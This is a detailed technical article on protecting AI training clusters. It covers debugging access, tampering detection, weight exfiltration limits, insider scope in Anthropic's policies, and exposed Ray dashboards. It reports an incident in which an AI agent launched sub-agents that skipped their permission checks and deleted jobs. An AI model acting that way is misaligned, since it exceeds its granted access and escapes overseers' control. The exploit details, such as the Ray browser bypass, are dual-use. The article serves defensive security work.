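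The two sides agree on what the `nodes/proxy` permission allows but disagree about the remedy. Kubernetes (2026) calls it "effectively a node-level superuser capability" in the announcement for version 1.36, released in April. That version made the narrower permissions a permanent part of Kubernetes, so a tool can read measurements without permission to run commands. But old `nodes/proxy` grants still work after the upgrade. Administrators have to find and replace them, and should allow only trusted addresses to connect to the kubelet's port, 10250.

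### What Slurm's login restriction separates

On Slurm clusters, the SSH module pam_slurm_adopt keeps out users who have no job on the node, but it doesn't limit what the users it admits can reach. They keep their account, group memberships, home directory and network access. A researcher who works on two projects can therefore open both projects' files from a node running a job for only one of them.

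The restriction is strongest when each node runs only one user's jobs. On a shared node, two users with jobs can both log in, and only ordinary file and process permissions separate them. When a user with several jobs on a node connects from a login node, the module usually can't identify the intended job and attaches the session to the newest one. SchedMD offers a setting that refuses the connection instead.

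The module can fail without anyone noticing. CoreWeave tells customers to write the rule so that the system skips it if the module's file is missing. This keeps a missing file from blocking logins, but it also means that a node without the file admits anyone with a valid key. CoreWeave's compute nodes are containers that lose the rule whenever they restart, so a start-up script has to add it again each time. The simplest test is to try logging in to a node where the tester has no job, and to do so again after every change to the node's software image.

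SchedMD warns that multi-factor authentication may also stop the pam_slurm_adopt module from attaching sessions to jobs. Skouson (2024), in *pam_slurm_adopt with keyboard-interactive authentication failing*, reported such a problem on a system where logins with SSH keys worked correctly. A separate setting controls whether the module allows a login when it can't attach the session. Administrators who depend on the restriction should set it to refuse.

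### When the cluster has only one tenant

Wiz considers the NVIDIA flaw most dangerous in cloud services where different customers share hardware. Helton thinks the Kubernetes permission is much more likely to be a threat in clusters that have several tenants or rely on nodes as a security boundary. These assessments partly support the argument that a laboratory with its own cluster has little isolation to lose, because everyone on the cluster works for the same organisation, which owns all the weights, and the cluster holds no other customer's data.

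The argument works only if everyone with an account is allowed to see everything on the cluster, which is unlikely at a large laboratory. OpenAI requires approval for access to sensitive resources, and Meta's research clusters mix small development jobs with very large training runs. A researcher who has clearance for an experiment but not for the company's main model is in effect a separate tenant from the people training that model, even though they all work for the same company.

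Cloud providers' tools can limit which data each user's jobs reach. Google Cloud, for example, describes a project in which many users launch jobs under different service accounts, each with access to only certain data. But Google allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, so a team of 100 could not give each member a separate account within that limit. It would have to group people by project or clearance, or split the work across several Google projects.

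Clearances are harder to enforce in interactive sessions than in jobs. Slurm supports SELinux, a Linux security system that labels processes and files and can block access even when ordinary file permissions allow it. A laboratory could use these labels to separate clearances. But SchedMD warns that an SSH session attached to a job does not necessarily get the job's label, so the laboratory would need to test what people can open from an SSH session as well as from a job.

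Even when everyone has the same clearance, isolation limits the damage from a stolen account or a careless command. To decide how much isolation a cluster needs, an operator can list everyone who can open a shell on any node and ask whether each of them could safely have root on all the nodes. If even one of them could not, the sensitive runs need their own nodes, storage permissions and service accounts.

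## Protecting a running job from being altered

A person with a shell in a training job can usually change the job as well as inspect it. Tenant isolation doesn't prevent this, because the session normally runs under the job's own account. The damage may be hard to notice, because a job with a slightly wrong learning rate or a few repeated batches keeps running and produces a model that is a little worse or that differs in ways nobody tests for.

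| What changes | Permission needed | When it takes effect | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a rank | Right to attach a debugger | At once | A record of the attachment, if logging was on |
| Code and installed libraries | Write access to the files | Usually at the next restart | Files that differ from the approved version |
| Data order | Write access to the dataset's index or the data loader's saved position | When the job next reads it | Logged batches that differ from the planned order |
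| Random seed | Write access to the launch script or settings | At the next restart | The seed in the job's log |
| Hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate) | Write access to the settings, or use of a service that changes them live | At the next restart, or at once through the service | Logged values that differ from the approved ones |
| Checkpoint | Write access to checkpoint storage | When the job next resumes from it | A file that differs from the one the job saved |

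Edits to code usually don't affect a running job until it restarts, because Python reads a library into memory when the program first imports it. A file's modification time is weak evidence of an edit, since the file's owner can reset it. If someone changes the seed, the starting number for the program's random choices, the new run looks as plausible as the old one, and only a comparison with the recorded seed reveals the change.

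Some interference needs no write access, because the account that owns a process can pause or kill it with an ordinary signal. Pausing one rank makes the whole job hang, but the node's process list shows that rank as stopped, which distinguishes a pause from most faults.

### The kernel's check on debuggers

Linux debuggers rely on a system call named ptrace. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *PTRACE(2)*, it lets one process observe and control another, and examine and change its memory. Linux traditionally allows this between any two processes of the same user. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* explains the danger: an attacker who takes over one of a user's programs can attach to the others, such as SSH sessions, and extract credentials. Yama is an optional part of the kernel that restricts attachment through a setting called `ptrace_scope`, which has four levels:

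- **0:** a process can attach to any other process of the same user.
- **1:** a process can attach only to processes descended from it, unless the target has named it as a debugger or it holds the capability `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`.
- **2:** only a process with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` can attach.
- **3:** no process can attach, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that nobody can change the setting afterwards, short of a reboot.

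Level 1 gives little protection against the people who write the training code, because their code can authorize a debugger. At level 2, whoever grants the `SYS_PTRACE` capability decides who can attach one, and py-spy needs that same capability in a Kubernetes container. Level 3 blocks py-spy and gdb even for root, so an engineer can't read the stacks of a hung process, and rebooting the node to lower the level would kill the process.

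The setting applies to the whole host, including every container on it. Python's documentation gives a command that lowers it to 0 until the next reboot, and advises using the command only in trusted environments. If an engineer runs it to study one hang and forgets to restore the old value, every job on the node is left less protected. Operators can catch this by monitoring the value on each node.

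No `ptrace_scope` level allows py-spy while blocking tools that change the job. Linux has two levels of access check, which *Documenting ptrace access mode checking* calls read and attach. The read check covers minor details such as a process's environment variables. Copying a process's memory or writing to it requires the attach check. py-spy therefore needs the same permission as a program that overwrites the learning rate, and an engineer given `SYS_PTRACE` to print a stack trace could also use it to change the job. An operator who wants to allow only reading has to control which program uses the permission.

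### Python's debugging interface

Before Python 3.14, a tool had to use a debugger such as gdb to inject code into a live Python process. This could crash the process if, for example, it was allocating memory at the time. *PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024) specifies the safer interface described earlier. A script submitted through this interface can do anything the training code can do, including changing the weights in GPU memory.

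On Linux, using Python's remote debugging interface requires permission to attach to the target process and the ability to supply a file that the process can read. Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that the interface adds no new security risk, because anyone with those rights could already run code in the process. They are right about permissions, but the interface also lowers the skill required, since a single call to `sys.remote_exec` now does what used to take detailed knowledge of the interpreter. They also warn that anyone who can overwrite the script before the interpreter reads it can run their own code instead. Debugging scripts should therefore be kept out of directories that other people can write to.

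CPython, the standard Python interpreter, includes the interface by default. There are three ways to turn it off:

- set the environment variable `PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG` to any value, even an empty one;
- start Python with the option `-X disable-remote-debug`;
- build Python with `--without-remote-debug`, which leaves the code out altogether.

Researchers often control the launch command, so they can undo the first two methods. The third is harder to undo, unless researchers can use a container image with their own copy of Python. Disabling the interface takes little away from a production run, because py-spy can still read stacks and the interface can fail during a hang anyway. But disabling it doesn't stop gdb, so an operator who wants to prevent changes to memory must also restrict ptrace.

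Where the interface stays on, its use can trigger an alert. Just before running a script, the interpreter raises an audit event containing the script's path, and an administrator's code can log the event or refuse the script. The event doesn't include the script's contents, so investigators also need a saved copy of the file. Because the administrator's code runs inside the process it watches, somebody who can write to that process's memory might disable it. The kernel's audit log should therefore provide a second record, and the node should send both records elsewhere immediately, before anyone with root can delete them.

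These alerts are useful only if someone can tell routine ones from suspicious ones. Running py-spy across the 320-rank job described earlier would produce at least 320 attachments within minutes, all legitimate. An attachment to a healthy job with no open incident is much rarer, and it is worth asking the person who made it why they did.

### The ByteDance intern case

In the best-known dispute over tampering with training jobs, ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that in August it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training tasks (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). The company said that claims of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated", and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

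ByteDance then sued, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024. According to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*, the company alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training, out of frustration over how the team allocated resources. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models. The company notice covered in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* mentions only a research project, which fits better with ByteDance's statement that its large models were unaffected.

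The court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. Accounts of the total differ. Bloomberg saw a ruling that also took away the intern's wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), but the former intern says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus legal costs.

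In a podcast that month, the former intern admitted to interfering with a colleague's program. He said he did this by hand about five times in roughly ten days, using code that stopped or stalled the program. He denied wanting the GPUs for himself and said he was reacting to how the colleague treated others.

Three named people who worked on a ByteDance video model vouch for a document that gives a very different account. According to the document, the interference affected two projects over four months. The team discovered it by chance on 30 July 2024, when someone noticed altered code in PyTorch's data loader inside a container on one machine. The login records showed logins only by the machine's owner and the intern. This is one side's account, and neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to it when 凤凰网 published its article.

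A ban on debuggers would probably have made little difference on either account, because stopping a program requires only control over its processes, and editing a library requires only write access to a file. If the colleagues' account is accurate, comparing the installed libraries with an approved copy at each restart could have exposed the change much sooner.

In a separate Beijing case, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, according to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026). The case involved deleted data, which colleagues are likely to notice sooner than a small edit to a running job.

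### Checking code and checkpoints

The simplest protection for code is a read-only mount, which lets processes in the container read the code and libraries but not write to them. Root on the host can undo it, and root in a privileged container usually can too. Python also looks for libraries in several directories, sometimes including the user's home directory, so the launch settings have to prevent it from loading an unapproved copy from outside the mount.

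Restarting in a fresh container discards any edits someone made inside the old one. ByteDance's one-minute restarts reuse existing containers, which saves time but could let an edited library persist across restarts.

The program that launches the job can also check its code. A reviewer approves a version and signs a list of hashes, one for each code and settings file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. At each restart, the launcher recalculates the hashes and doesn't start the job if one fails to match. This check can't detect changes made to memory after the job starts, or bad changes that the reviewer missed. The ByteDance job that went through 28 runs in ten days would have needed nearly three approvals a day, and a busy reviewer may not read every change closely.

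Checkpoints also need protection from alteration, because they can contain the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. Some older PyTorch checkpoint formats can also carry code that runs when the file loads. Each rank can hash its own part of the checkpoint while saving it and send the hash to a log that the job's account can add to but not edit. The job then checks the checkpoint against these hashes before it resumes. If 1,000 ranks share a 10-terabyte checkpoint, each hashes 10 gigabytes, which takes about ten seconds at one gigabyte per second.

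A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the checkpoint file since the rank hashed it, but it doesn't reveal whether someone altered the weights in memory before then. Hashes can also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a job resumes on a different number of GPUs and software splits the checkpoint into new files. The log therefore needs the hashes from both before and after the split.

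Many jobs keep copies of the same weights on different ranks, so regularly comparing the copies would reveal an edit to one of them in memory. The comparison would miss a change to a gradient, because the next collective spreads that change to every copy.

### Replaying part of a run

Replay can detect changes that these checks miss. Suppose a job saved checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 10,100. A checker loads the first, runs the approved code on the recorded batches for 100 steps, and compares the result with the second. If the two match bit for bit, the original computation almost certainly followed the approved code and settings. The checker has to take the code, settings and batch order from records that the job's users can't edit. Otherwise the replay may repeat the tampering and still match.

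An edit to the weights at step 10,050 would make the segment containing that step fail when replayed. Every later segment would start from the edited weights and pass, so the checker has to replay the right segment to find the edit. Replaying every segment would roughly double the compute used by the run. Replaying a random 1% of segments adds about 1% to the compute and has a 1% chance of catching an edit in a single segment. If altered code stays in place for 100 segments, the chance of catching it rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

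Bitwise comparison works only if the same inputs always give exactly the same result, and on large training jobs they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Some GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and a collective operation may use a different order on a different set of machines. PyTorch has repeatable versions of many operations, but they are often slower. An exact replay generally also needs the same type of GPU, the same software versions and the same division of work among ranks.

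If training is not exactly repeatable, the checker has to accept differences up to the size of those between two untampered replays, so it misses tampering with a smaller effect. Rounding differences tend to grow with each step, so replaying shorter segments allows a stricter comparison but requires more checkpoints.

Silent data corruption can make a replay differ from the original run, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a person interfered. Repeating the replay on other machines shows whether the first replay was at fault. If the new results agree with each other and differ from the original, investigators can check who logged in or attached a debugger during the replayed segment of the original run.

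Frequent restarts make small unapproved changes harder to notice. A restart can legitimately change the code, the batch order, the settings or the number of GPUs, and any of these may shift the loss slightly. If someone alters the learning rate in the same restart as an approved bug fix, the team may blame the fix for the shift. Recording the exact code and settings at every restart lets a reviewer tell the two changes apart, and the person who restarted the job can then explain any difference from the approved version.

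## Keeping weights from leaving through a permitted session

Copying a model's weights doesn't change the training job, so the hashes and replays that reveal tampering don't detect theft. Anyone with a stolen copy can run the model on their own machines, without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. A debugging session often includes permission to read the weights, so the operator also has to control what leaves the cluster and how many people can open such a session.

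### Where a session finds the weights

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). By Wan and colleagues' figure, the Adam optimizer needs another six times as much memory, or 12 TB, for a total of 14 TB. With 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory per GPU, the training job needs at least 175 GPUs, or 22 nodes of eight. If the job splits the weights evenly across the nodes, each node holds about 91 GB of them in GPU memory, less than 5% of the model.

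A session on one node may find much more than that elsewhere:

| Place | What a session on one node finds | What lets it read them |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The node's own share of the weights | The right to attach to a rank or run code inside it |
| Host memory (the server's ordinary memory) | Pieces of a checkpoint that the job is saving or keeping there | Usually the same right, or root on the host |
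| Local disk | Pieces that the node has saved, and any backups it holds for other nodes | Read permission on the files |
| Shared checkpoint storage | The whole model, once for each checkpoint kept | Read permission on the files, or the job's storage credentials |

Shared storage exposes the weights most, because it holds the complete model and every node may be able to read it. But a job normally reads a checkpoint only when it starts, and many cloud storage services can let an account add files without letting it read existing ones. An operator could therefore load the starting checkpoint under one account and run the job under a second, write-only account. A shell opened later under the job's account could not read the stored checkpoints, though it could still access the weights in memory.

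### The ways out of the cluster

The most obvious way to get weights out is to send them to a network destination that the cluster allows. Training jobs may need to download software packages, fetch code or send measurements to a tracking service. Operators usually list the permitted destinations and send all outbound traffic through a gateway that blocks everything else. It is safer to run internal copies of services that accept uploads, because these are riskier than services that only serve downloads.

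Weights can also leave through cloud storage. The storage service can copy a file from one storage area to another within its own systems, so the data never passes through the cluster's gateway. Operators therefore need a separate rule for these copies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses its cloud providers' policy controls to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

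The session's own connection can also carry files out, because SSH can transfer files as well as text and some browser terminals offer downloads. An operator can turn off file transfer and limit how much data each session may send, while leaving enough capacity for a person to read output.

Notebook outputs and code repositories are easy to overlook as ways for weights to leave the cluster. A notebook normally saves its results in the same file as its code, so copying the notebook also copies any weights or training examples printed in it. Limiting the size of outputs and keeping notebooks in storage inside the cluster reduce this risk. Code repositories need similar limits, because people can commit data files along with code.

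### How long the weights take to leave

A limit on outbound bandwidth makes the size of the weights an obstacle to stealing them. The time a transfer takes, in seconds, is

time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second.

The 2 TB model is 16 trillion bits. Transferring it out takes 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or 16 million seconds (about 185 days) at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s). The table applies the same formula to other things a session might reach. The sizes of the last three are illustrative.

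| Item | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters with optimizer state | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| One trillion parameters, weights only | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Eight billion parameters, weights only | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
| Small fine-tuning file | 200 MB | Under a second | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
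| Code repository | 50 MB | Under a second | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Access token or key | 2 kB | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

An operator should set the outbound transfer limit according to the size of the weights alone, since a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state. Companies also often keep smaller versions of a model for serving customers, so the limit has to be low enough to protect the smallest valuable copy within reach. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and could be copied out in 46 days at 1 Mbit/s.

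The limit also has to apply to the whole environment. A cap of 1 Mbit/s on each of 1,250 nodes allows 1.25 Gbit/s in total, enough to move the 2 TB model in about three and a half hours.

Limiting transfer speed protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. At 1 Mbit/s, a thief who goes unnoticed for a week gets at most 76 GB, less than 4% of the model. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief can copy the whole model in under two days. An operator who expects to detect a transfer within three days, and wants to lose no more than a tenth of the weights by then, needs a total limit of about 6 Mbit/s. A partial copy is much less useful than a full one, because a model with most of its layers missing doesn't work.

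Ordinary debugging can fit within such a limit. If each stack trace from the 320-rank hang described earlier is 20 kB, the full set is 6.4 MB and takes 51 seconds to transfer at 1 Mbit/s. Memory dumps and detailed GPU traces can be far larger, so researchers need tools for analysing them inside the cluster. Even larger legitimate transfers, such as copying a finished model to the machines that will serve it, need a separate, approved route that an interactive session can't use.

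A bandwidth limit also works when nobody is watching the session. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company didn't log that employee's AI use, and the agent started other agents that skipped their permission checks. Anthropic discovered them because one deleted many jobs, probably by mistake. Copying a file would have caused no such visible damage, but a bandwidth limit at the gateway would have slowed the transfer whether a person or an agent started it.

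### What a bandwidth limit leaves exposed

Bandwidth limits do little to protect small files. At 1 Mbit/s, the 50 MB code repository in the table takes about seven minutes to copy out, and it may describe training methods that took years to develop. An access token takes almost no time to copy out and may give access to other systems that have no bandwidth limit. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because making the repository take as long to copy out as the weights do at 1 Mbit/s would require a limit of about 25 bits per second, or roughly three characters of text per second.

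Fine-tuning files are a less obvious case. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model for a particular purpose. One common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a square table of weights with 8,192 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 (a setting that controls its size) consists of two thin tables, 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, 1/256 of the 67 million in the original. An adapter is nearly useless without the model it was trained for, but if that model is public or the thief already has a copy, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing.

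These files need other protections. Tokens that expire quickly and work only from approved network addresses are of little use elsewhere. Anthropic's systems, for example, reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. For code and adapters, the main protection is to give each session only the files its task needs.

### Anthropic's controls

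Anthropic is the clearest public example of a laboratory using outbound limits to protect weights. It introduced them in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and gives no figure for them. The company expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into its systems. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

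To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect and respond to threats. An operator without that knowledge would probably block legitimate work at first, or set the limit too high to keep weights from leaving.

The other main measure was two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve an employee's request for access to weights and makes the permission expire automatically. On a training cluster, this protects the weights only if it also covers shells, because a shell running under the job's account may be able to read a checkpoint without a request.

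In October 2024, Anthropic published plans, which it described as non-binding, that dealt with this more directly. They included research tools that work without direct access to weights and an end to persistent high-privilege access. By February 2026, its list of notable controls included hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and separation between networks of different sensitivity. It also runs automatic tests, for example to check that two nodes can't exchange traffic when they shouldn't be able to. A similar test could check a gateway's limit by trying to send a large dummy file through it.

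### The insiders outside the standard

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers from stealing weights, including criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders. "Sophisticated" insiders are out of scope. Anthropic defines them only by their access, not their skill. The term covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who "can request time-limited access" to them.

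A training node processes weights, so a researcher with a shell there is a sophisticated insider under this definition, even if they know little about security. So is a colleague who has no session but is allowed to request one. Replacing standing access with access on request may reduce the risk considerably, but it doesn't bring those people within the standard.

The exclusion still applies, but Anthropic now uses its risk reports to explain what the ASL-3 protections cover. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, no longer defines insiders in its main text, though Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving those protections. The February 2026 risk report repeats the definition and says that defending against such insiders would take more security investment than the company has made so far. According to ai.rud.is, the August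 report still excludes them and adds that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard.

Until May 2025 the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion because it saw the weapons risk behind ASL-3 as involving large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets around safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For the danger of AI speeding up its own development, the company was mainly concerned about sabotage by AI systems, which doesn't require stolen weights.

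The argument about numbers is weak, because one thief who publishes the weights gives everyone a copy. The comparison with jailbreaks is stronger, but only while jailbreaking remains much easier than theft. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, this is changing, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close other routes to a model without safeguards.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can do the work of its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Under that standard, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The company says it can't commit to this alone. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. The blogger thezvi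 writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ASL-3 is already inadequate, because Anthropic now has an unreleased model whose theft would be "extremely bad".

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy as revised in May 2025. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which, according to the post, include teams at those three companies. With an executive's support, such a team could get physical access to the machines that hold the weights. The post describes an attempt as unlikely but possible, and argues that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

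One Anthropic employee replied in a public comment that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where the company deploys its models, including the clouds. Another said that the May 2025 change had put theft by a provider's executives out of scope, because people with authorized access at a partner company also count as insiders. The critic estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. The second employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. They had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorization, and could not explain why the definition referred to systems that process weights.

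The two readings differ for people such as data-centre technicians, who can reach the machines but aren't permitted to read the weights. The February 2026 report kept the broader wording. The 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including protections against insider threats and an approval process for access to deployed models. This supports the first employee's reply, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well those controls would stop a provider's own administrators.

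If a laboratory rents its training cluster, its list of people who can reach the weights should include the provider's staff who have root access to the hosts, unless the hardware prevents those staff from reading the weights.

### Reducing the number of people with access

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND made the more basic recommendation that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and authorize fewer people to access them. It also recommended hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use a model, to make extracting the weights harder.

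The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. If we assume that each person has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of an account that someone else uses to steal them, then with 200 people the chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 20 people it is about 2%. Real risks vary between people and are not independent, but removing unused access reduces the total risk with almost no effect on research.

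The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions for developers whose models may pose systemic risks. The code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories should protect unreleased parameters against insiders as well as outside attackers. They should explicitly authorize each person and program that needs access, require multi-factor authentication, and review permissions at least every six months. They should also limit how many people can reach the parameters through an interface that lacks special hardening such as a cap on how much the interface can output.

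The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased parameters. This covers researchers who are out of scope under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. An ordinary shell has no special hardening, so a company that follows the code should check everyone who can open one on a node that holds weights, even if they only use it to read logs.

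## Closing notebook servers and cluster dashboards to outsiders

An operator can limit who opens a session only if every session requires a login. If a notebook server or cluster dashboard answers requests from the internet, anyone who finds it may be able to run code on the cluster without an account.

### Why these services amount to a shell

A notebook gives nearly the same access as a shell because the server runs whatever code a cell contains. Anyone whose requests the server accepts can therefore do whatever the server's account can do.

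A cluster dashboard can also let outsiders run code, though this is less obvious because it looks like a page of charts. The best-documented case is the Python framework Ray. Its dashboard lists a cluster's nodes, jobs and logs, and the same port, 8265 by default, accepts new jobs. A job is a command line that Ray runs. Ray's *Security* documentation warns that anyone who can reach the ports for the dashboard, job submission or the interactive client can execute arbitrary code. Ray also lets a job choose which nodes it runs on, so one open port can give an outsider the equivalent of a shell on every node in the cluster.

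### How a private service becomes public

Jupyter and Ray's dashboard normally listen on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, so they accept connections only from the same machine. To open the page from a laptop, people change the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections from every network the machine is connected to. They also do this in containers, because nothing outside a container can reach a service on the container's own loopback address. The setting then gets into images and launch scripts, which other people reuse on machines with more open networks.

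Jupyter also generates a random token when it starts and requires visitors to enter it. Setting an empty token turns that check off, which is convenient for a quick test but easy to forget to undo.

Tunnels are another common cause of exposure. An SSH tunnel normally forwards a port to one person's laptop and stays private, but public tunnel services give the notebook a web address that anyone can open. The tunnel starts from inside the cluster, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it.

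Cloud settings can also expose a notebook server or dashboard to the internet without anyone intending it. A new virtual machine may get a public address automatically, and on several clouds a Kubernetes service of type `LoadBalancer` gets one unless the configuration specifies an internal address.

### Ray and the trusted network

Ray's developers designed it for a network on which every machine and user is trusted. Until November 2025, the open-source version had no built-in authentication for the dashboard or the job interface, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), a post from Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. Operators had to protect the cluster themselves by putting a firewall or a login page in front of it.

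In 2023 this behaviour received a vulnerability number, CVE-2023-48022. Ray's developers disputed it because they considered running submitted code to be the software's purpose and did not intend Ray for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment". They published configuration advice but no patched version.

Attackers were already using the open interface by late 2023. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which intruders compromised thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data. In November 2025 Oligo's researchers reported a second campaign, by different attackers, that may have begun in September 2024 (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0*). The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every node, then used the captured clusters to look for more. When GitHub closed the account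 that distributed their software, they opened another within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz argue that disputing a vulnerability leaves organisations running software that attackers can exploit, with no patch to prompt them to act. A system built to run code can check who is submitting a job, even though, as Ray's developers rightly say, it can't distinguish a good job from a malicious one. Without that check, a single wrong firewall rule gave strangers control of the whole cluster.

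### What the count of 230,000 servers measures

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though elsewhere in the same post they say over 200,000. The data came from Shodan, a search engine that scans internet addresses and records which services respond, so the figure is the number of addresses that looked like Ray dashboards to a scanner.

Scans for exposed servers show that exposure is common, but nobody can derive from them how many training clusters were open. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers, and researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. One dashboard can represent a laptop or an entire cluster, such as the one with more than a thousand nodes that the attackers captured. Counts also differ between scanners. The vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces an August 2026 post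 from another search engine, FOFA, advertising more than a million matches.

### Authentication arrives, switched off

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added a feature that requires a token from every user and node. Saglam's announcement called the feature "opt-out", but VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, recorded that 2.52.0 left it off unless someone set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Upgrading alone therefore didn't close an exposed dashboard.

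According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In 2.59, if no token exists, `ray start --head`, the usual command for starting a cluster by hand, still starts the cluster without authentication and only logs a warning. In 2.61, the command fails instead.

A Ray token is a weak form of identity. Everyone on the cluster shares the same one, so it can't be used to tell who submitted a job. It never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted in the user's home directory, which on many training clusters is shared between nodes. Unless the traffic is encrypted separately, the token also crosses the network in readable form. Ray's developers describe the token as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement.

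### An attack through the developer's browser

The same release fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity that affected even dashboards listening only on loopback. GitHub's advisory *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025) attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to authenticate the job interface.

Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains the flaw. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari let a page's code change that header (Chrome doesn't). To get around the browser's rule that a page may not control another site's service, the attacker pointed their own domain name at the developer's machine, so that the browser treated the machine as part of the malicious site. A developer running Ray who opened a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement could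 have commands run on their machine without clicking anything.

On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. In the entry, reproduced in stack.watch's *Ray RCE via Browser Before 2.52.0 (User-Agent Bypass)*, CISA warns developers who use Ray as a development tool and tells federal agencies to follow its requirements for checking whether attackers have already got in. Saglam gives the agencies' deadline to act as 20 August, three days after the listing, while stack.watch's copy gives 21 August. The listing shows that attacks took place but not how many succeeded.

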